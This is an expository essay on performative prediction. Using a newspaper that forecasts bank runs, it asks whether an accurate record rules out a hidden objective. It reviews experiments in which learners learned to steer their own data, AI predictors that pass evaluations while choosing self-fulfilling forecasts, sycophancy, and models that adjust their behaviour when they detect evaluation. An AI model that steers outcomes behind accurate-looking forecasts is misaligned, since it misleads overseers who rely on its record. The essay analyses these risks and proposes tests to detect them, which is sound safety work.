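Whether no-regret learning teaches a predictor to steer depends on how regret is defined. If we compare the newspaper with rivals on the outcomes that actually occurred, a newspaper that always prints 0.9 has no regret, because 0.9 is the best fixed forecast for its own records. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under this definition, average regret vanishes exactly when average prediction error does. They contrast this with work by Jagadeesan and colleagues, which scores each rival on the outcomes it would have caused itself. By that standard, the newspaper would have scored 0.036 better per bank by printing 1, and no-regret algorithms converge to the performative optimum. A developer who knows only that an algorithm has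 "no regret" therefore doesn't know whether it rewards steering.

Prediction markets are another case. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the market's forecast is close to a stable point if each trader has little weight. For example, let the public forecast be the average of 100 reports, each with its own Brier score. One trader can move the public forecast by only a hundredth of any change in their report, so the term $f'(p)(1-2p)$ shrinks by a factor of 100. The market can settle at about 0.097 or about 0.907, depending on where trading starts. With a single trader we are back to a forecast of 1. (The result assumes that traders care only about their scores and don't act together. A syndicate with a bet against the bank is one large trader.)

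None of these procedures selects a stable point because of its effects. If training used only these procedures, a predictor's accuracy at 0.9 would be evidence of where it started, but not of any aim.

### How influence can earn a reward

Training can restore the missing term $f'(p)(1-2p)$ without anyone adding it explicitly. Trying different forecasts in the world and keeping the ones that score better is enough.

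Developers often save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and choose one to release. Suppose the newspaper has two, one that prints 0.88 for every bank and one that prints 0.92. On records collected under a forecast of 0.9, both have a loss of 0.0904. The newspaper then runs a field trial, using each checkpoint in half of its cities. The loss is 0.101 for the first and 0.080 for the second, because the higher forecast caused more runs and made them easier to predict. The newspaper keeps the second, trains new versions from it, and holds another trial. After enough rounds it prints 1, although every training step held outcomes fixed.

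This kind of selection is noisy, and telling those two checkpoints apart reliably would take about 2,200 banks for each. But even unreliable selection can favor one checkpoint on average, and a service with millions of users can collect that many outcomes in minutes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment as one of the subtler ways training can reward influence.

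Reinforcement learning does the same thing explicitly. The system acts, the world responds, and training makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. If the reward is the realised accuracy of a published forecast, the gradient that training estimates includes the forecast's effect on the outcome.

Most large language models go through a version of this, in which people rate answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly. Bengio and colleagues argue that this rewards answers for their effect on the evaluator, and they point to *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They cite Myra Cheng and colleagues' 2026 study in *Science*, whose title states that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". That is evidence that such models affect people, but not that training selected them for the effect. The evidence also concerns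 approval rather than forecast accuracy. The loop is similar, though, because the person who judges the answer has already been exposed to it.

### The same loss with a different outer loop

An experiment from 2020 isolated what switches this behaviour on. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built tasks so small that a learner with a reason to change its own data would certainly do so. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance, however long it trained, and *revealed* if it would. (The incentive is hidden from the learner. A hidden objective, in the sense used here, is hidden from the designers.)

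The first task is to predict two random numbers, both with mean zero, under squared error. The best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops being random in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's whole variance from the error in the next round. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5.

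The second task adapts the prisoner's dilemma so that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The agent is set to value only the current round, so it should defect every time, and cooperation counts as failure.

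Plain learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common method for tuning the settings of a learning algorithm. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including what they have learned, and randomly varies their settings. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed. Shorter intervals made failure more frequent because they allowed more rounds of selection. Larger populations also made it more frequent because they were more likely to contain a learner that had learned to steer by chance.

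The outer loop's longer horizon may explain some of these failures, since a learner that invests early in an interval has the benefit by the time of the comparison. It doesn't explain the failures that occurred when the interval was a single step, which left no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest a second mechanism. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so it tends to be in a good position already, and selection favours its present behaviour because of that position.

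Experiments tested each mechanism separately. When a standard reinforcement learning method replaced population-based training as the outer loop, the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as the first explanation predicts. The test of the second explanation used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each move, without an outer loop. If the previous move were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But this agent mostly repeats its previous move, so it usually gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

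The Q-learning result is a problem for the reassuring argument at the start of this section. The training did not reward the agent for later consequences, but the correlation in the data produced by its own habits was enough to teach it to steer.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in topics they saw and less loyal when they disliked the top article. The recommender was a small neural network that predicted clicks, and the outer loop, population-based training, compared 20 of these networks by accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. In many runs, the audience collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

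Some of that extra drift could be a side effect of better predictions, so it is fairer to compare recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders with population-based training changed their users less than ordinary ones did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive.

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of an investment goes to the next learner. In the two small tasks, this brought failures down to nearly the level of plain learning, except that with ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation. For newspapers, the equivalent would be to move each predictor to a new city every day. This would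 help only if depositors didn't read other cities' papers and were influenced by yesterday's forecast rather than today's. Our bank's depositors react to the current forecast, so the predictor would receive the gain before it moved.

Krueger and colleagues built the influence into these environments, so the experiment can't show how common such influence is. The learners were also tiny, and none of them planned anything. The experiment does show that the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a learner exploits its influence. A developer could inspect the loss, find that it rewards only accuracy, and still get a system that changes its audience.

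### The Predict-O-Matic debate

In 2019 Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story in which the people around a powerful prediction machine argue over whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. The story set off a debate on the AI Alignment Forum about whether a predictor can steer without knowing that it exists.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that self-fulfilling prophecies would not arise by default. The post calls machine learning systems "dualists" about themselves, meaning that they look for patterns in data about themselves as they would in any other data. Finding a self-fulfilling forecast takes an extra step, which the post illustrates with a stock analyst who believes that a company will still be overvalued in a month but realises that publishing this would make investors sell. The analyst then looks for a column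 that would still be true after people read it. Plain prediction doesn't include this step, and a predictor can't use its own forecast as an input before making it.

Evan Hubinger objected in the comments on John_Maxwell's post that training favours simple models. He argued that a predictor that had to model itself to fit its data would contain both the machinery that makes its forecasts and a separate model of that machinery as part of the world. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and a predictor that did so would in effect recognise itself. John_Maxwell replied that sharing machinery isn't the same as recognition, just as someone can assume that all staplers work alike without concluding that they are all one stapler. Neither persuaded the other, and the question is partly empirical.

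Lukas Finnveden thought the disagreement came from people picturing different kinds of training. With a fixed set of past cases, the predictor can't affect the data used to score it. If it makes live forecasts and its loss depends on what happens next, training will favor models that find self-fulfilling forecasts. Finnveden added that developers could easily set up the second kind of training while thinking they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

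This is right about trial and error but not about live forecasting in general. As Finnveden acknowledged, a gradient step on yesterday's outcome still treats that outcome as a constant, so live gradient descent in the bank example ends at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it started. Training that tried random changes and kept those that lowered the realised loss would instead move from 0.9 to 1, which isn't a stable point.

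A predictor with no model of itself can nevertheless make self-fulfilling prophecies. Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple proof. There are two outcomes, A and B. A forecast of A is followed by A 99% of the time, and a forecast of B is always followed by B. The predictor estimates how often each outcome occurs, assumes that its forecasts have no influence, and picks each forecast at random in proportion to its estimates. If $p$ is the share of B among its forecasts, the share of B among the outcomes is

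$$p + 0.01\,(1-p)$$

which is always a little higher. Each round of learning removes 1% of what remains of A. A predictor that began at even odds would be forecasting A less than 1% of the time after about 390 rounds. Kosoy shows that it ends up forecasting B every time, perfectly accurate and quite unaware that it had any part in the result.

Demski illustrated the same point with a person who often asks a predictor what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the new regularities, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. This process leads to a self-fulfilling forecast even though the predictor isn't searching for one. Demski added that if the predictor can foresee this process, it may go straight to the final forecast.

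These examples involve influence without an aim, but a commenter called Bunthut described something closer to one. Applied to the bank, the idea is that the predictor doesn't identify the newspaper's forecasts as its own output, but has a rough description of them. The description is that the forecasts always come true and that, where several numbers would come true, the newspaper prints the most alarming. For the next bank, this description implies that the newspaper will print 0.9, that depositors will react, and that runs will follow nine times in ten. The predictor therefore outputs 0.9, the newspaper prints it, and the forecast is correct. The new record fits the description, so it gives no reason to revise it.

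Given the opposite description, the predictor would have predicted 0.1 and been just as correct. It selects between these answers using a belief about the world that its own predictions keep confirming. This belief behaves like a preference for runs, even though no training step rewarded runs or influence. The explanation is weak on how such a belief would start, but a few years of alarming forecasts from an ordinary retrained model would supply the evidence for it.

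Kosoy also raised the possibility that a real aim could shape the predictions. A powerful learner considers many hypotheses about what generates its data, and some of these may amount to intelligent agents with goals of their own. Such a hypothesis can gain credibility by predicting well until it has a chance to make a forecast that serves its goal. If that forecast turns out false, the learner trusts the hypothesis less, though perhaps too late, but if it is self-fulfilling, the learner trusts the hypothesis more. Performative settings are therefore where ordinary error correction would fail to remove such an aim. The debate offered arguments and toy models but no experiments, so it did not settle whether real training produces anything like this.

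### Training without a reward for consequences

One response is to forbid every reward for influence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a project at the research organisation LawZero to build a predictor that understands the world without preferring any particular future. They argue that neither a randomly initialised network nor the ideal it is trained towards, a disinterested scientist, has coherent goals. The danger is that the network acquires goals during training. They also note that performative prediction creates a dilemma, because a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose forecasts for their effects.

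Bengio and colleagues turn the project into a formal argument. Their predictor estimates the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. The central condition is consequence-invariant training. Informally, this means that the loss, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not reward or select a predictor because of the past, present or expected effects of deploying its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects, and training may correct it when its forecasts are inaccurate, but training must not penalize it for causing undesirable effects.

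The formal version uses symmetry. If training is consequence-invariant, it proceeds the same way when two futures that the prior treats as interchangeable are swapped throughout. A training objective that favoured one of the futures would fail this test, because it would favour the other after the swap.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what this rules out with a marker that moves one step left or right each round. If the published forecast gives a step to the right a probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore steer the marker anywhere while every forecast stayed calibrated. An invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so it can't pull the marker towards +5 from both sides without pulling equally towards −5. It can still pull the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection covers only outcomes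 that the prior treats alike, and a prior informed by banking history doesn't treat a bank run and a quiet week alike.

Invariance removes the direct reward for steering. The remaining worry is that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident, and for this Bengio and colleagues prove a bound. They fix a harmful event and call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it, behind a filter that withholds risky answers, raises the odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers. They then sort all possible predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same training loss. The bound is

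$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band when networks are initialised at random. The enrichment factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band. Within each band, at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ of the probability after training is on dangerous predictors, and averaging over the bands can't raise that figure. If one predictor in a million is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies that fraction by at most a hundred, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in ten thousand. If training multiplies it by a million, the bound is 1 and doesn't limit the chance at all.

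The answer therefore depends on the two numbers, and nobody can compute either. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm requires a mental-health chatbot's filter to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all ten thousand is $10^{-20000}$. They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

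However, an aim would break the independence assumption. If a single internal goal produced all ten thousand errors, the relevant number would be the fraction of predictors with that goal, which might be small but would be unrelated to $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues reply that the pattern of errors must be rare within its loss band whatever produces it, including an inner goal. That is plausible for random networks with a high loss, but sampling can hardly check it in the bands that matter most, because they contain very accurate predictors, which random initialisation almost never produces. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, and note that such a search could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small but not prove it.

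The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by coincidence. Hubinger's argument about simplicity suggests how that could happen. If predictors that recognise themselves are simpler, and training favours simple predictors, then it favours self-recognition even without rewarding consequences. Self-recognition isn't dangerous in itself, but it removes one obstacle to steering. Bengio and colleagues treat the limit on enrichment as a requirement of the theorem, which invariance makes plausible but does not prove. They also concede that one can hardly test for invariance from a system's behaviour, and they leave the exact relation between the two versions of invariance to future work.

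Bengio and colleagues count a predictor among the rare dangerous ones if it gives Kosoy's agent-like hypotheses more weight than the evidence warrants. But the ideal posterior might also give these hypotheses some weight, and the theorem measures safety against that posterior. The argument has to assume separately that the posterior is safe behind the filter. It also leaves out misuse, mistakes caused by a lack of data, and interactions between several such predictors. It describes requirements for a system, but there is no trained system yet to test them on.

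The bound has a more basic limit in the bank example, because it concerns harm from wrong estimates, and a forecast of 0.9 is correct once the newspaper has printed it. A newspaper that retrained its predictor each year on a fixed set of past records would satisfy the informal requirement each time and could still settle at 0.9, with nine banks in ten suffering runs. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would instead learn the whole reaction function, by estimating the chance of a run for each number the newspaper might print. Its estimates would show that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate if printed, and a separate deployment layer would have to choose among them.

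## From accuracy to objective, premise by premise

An editor whose newspaper has printed accurate forecasts for years might conclude that the predictor behind them has no hidden objective. The argument that this record is weak evidence has five premises:

1. Announcing a forecast changes the probability of the outcome.
2. The evaluation scores only outcomes that followed announced forecasts.
3. Every self-consistent forecast, or stable point, passes the evaluation.
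4. More than one self-consistent forecast is available, or the only one happens to serve the hidden objective.
5. A predictor with a hidden objective can reach the forecast it prefers at little cost in score.

If all five premises hold, predictors with hidden objectives pass about as often as predictors without them, so a pass does little to help the editor tell which kind the newspaper has. The argument concerns only how much the record should change the editor's mind, which we can quantify. It doesn't show that accurate predictors usually have hidden objectives.

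### How much a pass is worth

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the predictor has a hidden objective, and let $E$ be the fact that it passed. Bayes's theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The fraction after the equals sign is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a pass is under each hypothesis. Evidence affects the comparison of two hypotheses only through this ratio, as James Hawthorne (2018) explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*.

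The two illustrations below start from a 10% probability of a hidden objective. The pass rates are invented, although 95% is what an accurate predictor would achieve on a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

| | Illustration A: accurate forecasts serve the aim | Illustration B: the aim requires inaccurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without a hidden objective | 95% | 95% |
| Pass rate with a hidden objective | 90% | 5% |
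| Probability of a hidden objective after a pass | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| Probability of a hidden objective after a failure | 18% | 68% |

If 100 of 1,000 predictors have hidden objectives, then in illustration A, 90 of those 100 pass, along with 855 of the other 900. So 90 of the 945 that pass have a hidden objective. In illustration B, 5 of the 860 that pass have one.

A harder test doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the editor switches to a test so strict that only 0.95% of predictors without hidden objectives and 0.90% of those with them pass. The ratio is the same as in illustration A, so a pass still lowers the probability of a hidden objective only to 9.5%. Extra records and stricter calibration tests are useful only if they are harder to pass for a predictor with a hidden objective than for one without.

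A predictor that passes illustration A's test is very probably fine, with a probability of 90.5%, but that probability was already 90% before the test. The entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes firmness (how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence) from relevance (how much the evidence changed that probability). Glass and McCartney argue for measuring relevance by the likelihood ratio, while others prefer the difference between the probabilities before and after the evidence. The choice doesn't matter here because, for one hypothesis and one starting probability, a pass is stronger evidence in illustration B by all the usual measures.

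By the same theory, if failing a test makes a hidden objective more likely, passing must make it less likely, at least slightly. An editor who sees clumsy steering in every failure and skilful steering in every pass is ignoring this. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the same mistake with a forensic psychiatrist who counts a child's report of abuse as evidence of guilt, but would have counted the absence of a report the same way.

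Many weak passes can add up to strong evidence if the results are independent of each other under each hypothesis, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. Twenty such passes in illustration A would bring the probability down to 3.6%. But twenty years of accurate forecasts at 0.9 are not independent in this sense. A predictor that passed in the first year because 0.9 is a stable point will pass in the second year for the same reason, whatever its objective. The variety of the evidence matters more than the quantity. In the encyclopedia's example, finding a gene in tigers and elephants supports the claim that all mammals carry it better than finding it in tigers and lions does. Accurate forecasts for another thousand banks at 0.9 would likewise add little, because they repeat the same kind of test.

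### Small effects

Premise 1 seems safe if, as Fybish and Susnjak write, performative predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people. But the effect can be too small to matter. *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber's review of 35 years of classroom research, concludes that teachers' expectations sometimes fulfil themselves, but that the effects are typically small and may be more likely to fade than to accumulate. Jussim's *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* argues more broadly that people's expectations of each other match reality mainly because they reflect it rather than cause it.

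Predictions by machines can have small effects too. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated an early warning system for school dropout with nearly a decade of data, and the effect of the predictions that they measured was small. (The jump in graduation rates at a cutoff, mentioned earlier, comes from the same schools. A reaction can be abrupt without making much difference overall.)

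Where influence is this weak, the argument fails at its first step. If the slope of the reaction function stays between −0.1 and 0.1, there is only one stable point, and a newspaper whose forecasts are accurate to within one percentage point can have moved the run rate at most 0.11 percentage points away from that point. A good record would then be excellent evidence that the predictor wasn't pursuing an aim about runs, or at least wasn't making progress toward it.

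Still, classroom studies are a poor guide to how forecasts affect banks. A teacher's expectation reaches a pupil through one teacher's behaviour, whereas a published forecast reaches all the depositors at once, and each has reason to care what the others will do. Averages can also hide strong effects, and Jussim and Harber acknowledge in their review that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies may occur among students from stigmatized groups. So premise 1 needs evidence about the particular case, such as an estimate of performative power.

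### Questions the predictor can't influence

Premise 2 is false for any predictor that also answers questions whose outcomes it can't affect. If the newspaper's predictor has an excellent record on rainfall, perhaps we should trust its predictions about banks.

Such questions are more common than they look. Boeken and colleagues call a target *forecast-invariant* if its distribution doesn't depend on the forecast, and they show that rewording a question can make its target forecast-invariant. In their example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Cases stay low with distancing and rise without it, so every forecast of the case numbers is wrong. But a pair of conditional forecasts, "few cases with distancing, many without", is correct whatever the policymakers do, because the forecast can affect which policy they choose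 but not what happens under each one.

On a forecast-invariant question, the outcome doesn't move to meet the forecast, so shading the forecast produces an ordinary error that enough records will reveal. Accuracy there is strong evidence against any aim that would lead the predictor to shade those answers. (For conditional forecasts, the records have to include both policies, unlike those of the central bank that never made the loan.)

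Accuracy about rainfall is weak evidence of how a predictor will report on bank runs. A predictor whose objective favours runs gains nothing by misreporting rainfall, so it would be as accurate about rainfall as any other predictor, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The rainfall record is evidence against the predictor being careless or biased about everything. It is also some evidence about bank runs if one training process tends to instil the same reporting habit across all subjects. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and distinguishing a question about rain from a question about a bank is much easier than that.

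### Passing on one set of records

Premise 3 is true of calibration tests but not of every evaluation. An editor who required an average Brier loss below 0.1 would reject a newspaper that printed 0.6, because its loss is 0.24 even though its forecasts are calibrated. The argument still holds, because forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have a loss of 0.09 and pass. It requires only that the forecast that serves the hidden objective pass, and a loss threshold prevents that only when the preferred stable point is noisy. The editor also needs some basis for choosing the threshold, which records collected under a forecast of 0.6 can't provide.

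In another respect, premise 3 overstates what the evaluation shows, because a forecast can pass an evaluation on the available records without being self-consistent anywhere else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect a sample, such as an app's existing users, differently from the whole population of potential users. In the worst case, the sample "deceptively fulfills" the predictions while the population negates them. They model this case by letting the sample's data shift, within a limited distance, to wherever the model's loss is lowest, and the population's data shift to wherever the loss is highest. They then prove limits on how misleading performance on the sample can be, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

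In the newspaper example, the sample might be banks in the town where everyone reads the paper. A forecast of a 0.9 chance of a run comes true there. In the next town, people hear of the forecast only through the regulator, who responds by guaranteeing deposits, and hardly any banks suffer runs. An editor who checked only local banks would overestimate the predictor's accuracy, even before drawing any conclusion about its objective.

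### Few stable points, many aims

One objection to premise 4 is that many reaction functions have only one stable point. Another is that, even when there are several, few aims seem likely to coincide with any of them.

The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a predictor can use different stable points for different banks. Suppose its objective is best met when 30% of banks suffer runs. The bank example has no stable point at 0.3, and forecasting about 0.35 for every bank would produce a 30% run rate but make every forecast five points too high. The predictor could instead forecast 0.1 for three quarters of the banks and 0.9 for the rest. The overall run rate would still be 30%, and every forecast would be exactly right. By varying these proportions, it could produce any overall run rate from 10% to 90% with accurate forecasts, which is most of the 8% to 95% range that any forecasts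 could produce. It could also choose which banks suffer, leaving a pattern that is discussed as evidence in the next section.

This freedom disappears when there is only one stable point and the reaction is weak. The editor may not know which case applies, and in either case "the predictor has a hidden objective" covers many possible objectives. Hawthorne notes that likelihoodists, who accept only objective likelihoods as measures of evidence, consider composite hypotheses like this one unsuitable. Its pass rate depends on how we divide the probability among those objectives, and nobody has measured that for predictors.

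We can at least see how much the division matters. Suppose the pass rate is 90% for hidden objectives that accurate forecasts can serve, as in illustration A, and 5% for all others, as in illustration B.

| Share of hidden objectives that accurate forecasts can serve | Overall pass rate with a hidden objective | Probability of any hidden objective after a pass | Probability of one that accurate forecasts can serve, before and after a pass |
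|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 9.5% | 10%, then 9.5% |
| Half | 47.5% | 5.3% | 5%, then 5.0% |
| One in ten | 13.5% | 1.6% | 1%, then 1.04% |
| None | 5% | 0.6% | 0%, then 0% |

The objection is right that a pass is good evidence if accurate forecasts can serve only one hidden objective in ten, since the pass cuts the total probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 1.6%. But the reduction comes from objectives that would have shown up as errors. The probability of an objective that accurate forecasts can serve rises slightly, because the pass eliminates more of the alternatives. Such objectives account for two thirds of the remaining risk, and repeating the same test would do almost nothing to make them less likely.

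### The cost of steering and the chance of an aim

Premise 5 assumes that the predictor can find the stable point its objective favors. It can choose either 0.1 or 0.9 without lowering its expected score, but to identify 0.9 as self-consistent it has to estimate how depositors will react, which is hard. A predictor that tried to steer the outcome but misjudged those reactions would make errors that the editor could find.

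In the bank example, however, a rough estimate of the threshold is enough, as long as it correctly places the threshold somewhere below 0.8. A predictor that printed 0.8 would be wrong by only about two points, and ordinary retraining would take it the rest of the way to 0.9. Premise 5 is less secure where the basins are small or depositors react slowly.

Another reply to the whole argument is that ordinary training gives no reason to expect a hidden objective. Bengio and colleagues make the most developed case for this in their argument about consequence-invariant training. Suppose the editor accepts it and puts the starting probability of a hidden objective at one in 10,000 instead of one in ten. With the pass rates of illustration A, an accurate record then lowers that probability to about 0.95 in 10,000. The editor now has excellent grounds for confidence, but almost all of them come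 from the argument about training, not from the accurate record. Someone who knew nothing about how the predictor was trained couldn't get the same confidence from its score.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a system shows a statistical signature of intention when it reliably produces an outcome that it would almost never reach without aiming for it. A newspaper that steered to 0.9 wouldn't show this signature, because ordinary retraining often ends there too. They concede that a model might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so inspecting its stated reasoning wouldn't reduce the starting probability to zero.

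### What accuracy rules out

Accuracy usually rules out incompetence. Real banks differ in their balance sheets and depositors, and a predictor that had no information about these differences would give high forecasts to safe banks and low forecasts to weak ones. But this inference is weaker when the reaction to forecasts is strong. In the bank example, a newspaper that printed a random number between 0 and 1 for each bank would miss the true probability by only 2.8 points on average. An editor with a few dozen records could easily mistake that accuracy for skill.

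Accuracy is also evidence against aims that require visibly inaccurate forecasts. In the earlier case, a predictor aims for runs at 30% of banks when the only stable point is 10%. With a slope of 0.5, its forecasts have to miss by 20 percentage points to produce that rate. A standard test needs about 75 forecasts to catch a miss of this size 95% of the time. With that many forecasts, the editor is in the situation of illustration B, where a passed test lowers the probability of such an aim from 10% to 0.6%.

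With a slope of 0.9, the miss is just over two points. A test on the same 75 forecasts would detect it only about 6.5% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate, and a pass would lower the probability from 10% to 9.9%. The editor would need about 5,600 forecasts to get evidence as strong as in the first case.

Accuracy is therefore strong evidence against an aim when two conditions hold. First, pursuing the aim must require clearly wrong forecasts, either because the announcement has little effect on the outcome or because no self-consistent forecast comes close to an outcome that would serve the aim. Second, the editor must have enough records from cases where the aim would make a difference to notice the error. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest meeting the first condition in practice by using a predictor that reports self-consistent forecasts only in situations with a single stable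 point that people would welcome.

### Very good scores and very bad outcomes

A better score isn't always more reassuring, because steering can produce one as well as learning can, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out.

Suppose the editor knows the bank's reaction function and expects an ordinary retrained predictor to settle at 0.1 or 0.9, with a loss of about 0.09. Over 1,000 banks, the newspaper's average loss is 0.054. The standard error is about 0.008, so the result is nearly five standard errors better than the editor expected. A predictor that printed 1 to improve its score would have an expected loss of exactly 0.054.

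In most real cases the editor wouldn't know what score to expect, and a predictor with better information about each bank could also do unusually well. Say that 20% of steering predictors and 2% of others score that well. If the editor started with a 10% probability that the predictor was steering, the score would raise it to 53%. The score is evidence of steering, but not that the predictor's objective favors bank runs, since a predictor can also improve its score by making runs rarer. Perdomo even argues that a good predictor needs to steer.

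A bad outcome is also weak evidence of a bad aim, though people are quick to infer one from the other. Suppose the newspaper has settled at 0.9 and nine in ten banks have suffered runs. If there is no hidden objective and the first forecast was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, retraining ends at 0.9 in 40% of cases. If there is a hidden objective, and it is as likely to favour calm as runs, retraining ends at 0.9 in 50% of cases. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so this outcome raises the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 12%. Had the newspaper settled at 0.1, the probability would have fallen to 8.5%.

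An editor who thought that nine in ten hidden objectives would favour runs would raise their probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 20% after the disaster. That might justify an investigation, but the odds would still be four to one that the newspaper had only started from a high forecast.

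## Tests that could tell steering from honest forecasting

An editor who investigates a forecast of 0.9 needs to find out whether printing it changed how many banks suffered runs, and whether the predictor chose 0.9 because printing it would have that effect. The first question requires a test of influence, and the second requires a test of aims, in which an honest predictor and a steering one would behave differently.

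| Test | What the editor does | Honest predictor | Predictor that steers towards runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Withholds some forecasts, or prints one at random | Outcomes change with the announcement | Outcomes change in the same way |
| Completeness | Asks about forecasts that the newspaper did not print | Discloses that 0.1 would also come true | May conceal it |
| Selection | Collects many questions with several stable points | Lands where an innocent selection rule would | Lands on runs more often than that |
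| Swap | Changes which outcome the suspected aim would favour | Gives the same forecast | Changes the forecast to suit the aim |
| Inspection | Questions the model itself and examines its internals | Has no aim to find | May reveal traces of one |

### Does the forecast change the outcome?

The simplest test of influence is to withhold some forecasts. The predictor forecasts the chance of a run on each bank, and the editor tosses a coin to decide whether to print each forecast, then compares the two groups. Suppose the forecast is always 0.9, and runs hit 90% of the banks whose forecasts are printed but only 20% of the others. The forecast is exactly right for the first group, with an expected Brier loss of 0.09, and 70 percentage points too high for the second, with an expected loss of 0.65.

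An honest predictor would have the same record. Its job was to forecast what would happen once the forecast was public, and nine in ten of those banks did suffer runs. When the editor withholds the number, the situation the predictor described never arises. A predictor that wanted runs would also miss by 70 points, so the gap measures the effect of the announcement and doesn't reveal the motive.

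Hospitals could run a version of this test. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose treating some patients without using the risk score, so that the score can be updated on data its own use has not distorted. This group must be large enough to produce a good updated score without denying too many patients better-targeted care. The researchers give methods for finding the best size and try them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

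The editor could instead print one of two forecasts at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) work out this kind of test for yes-or-no predictions in *Actions Have Consequences*. The choice has to be random because a competent predictor gives high forecasts to weak banks, so in ordinary records runs are more common after high forecasts even if nobody reads the newspaper. Comparing banks with high and low forecasts in those records becomes more misleading as the predictor improves. Choosing the forecast at random makes the two groups of banks alike except for what the newspaper printed.

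Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the probabilities of a run after the two forecasts, and let $s = a_0 + a_1$. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of banks needed in each group as

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{s\,(2-s)}{2\,(a_0-a_1)^2}$$

where 3.84 is the threshold that a standard chi-squared test uses for a 5% false-alarm rate. With exactly $N$ banks per group, a typical result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Doubling $N$ raises the detection rate to about 80%.

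A handful of banks would be enough to compare forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. Both forecasts are accurate once printed, so the newspaper would not mislead its readers, but printing 0.9 instead of 0.1 would cause 80 extra runs per hundred banks. A less disruptive experiment would print either 0.85 or 0.95 where the newspaper now prints 0.9. Runs would follow 86.4% and 92.8% of the time, respectively, which leaves the average almost unchanged. The formula gives 177 banks per group, or about 360 for reliable detection. This experiment measures only the slope near 0.9, so it would show that forecasts affect runs but not that 0.1 is also a stable point.

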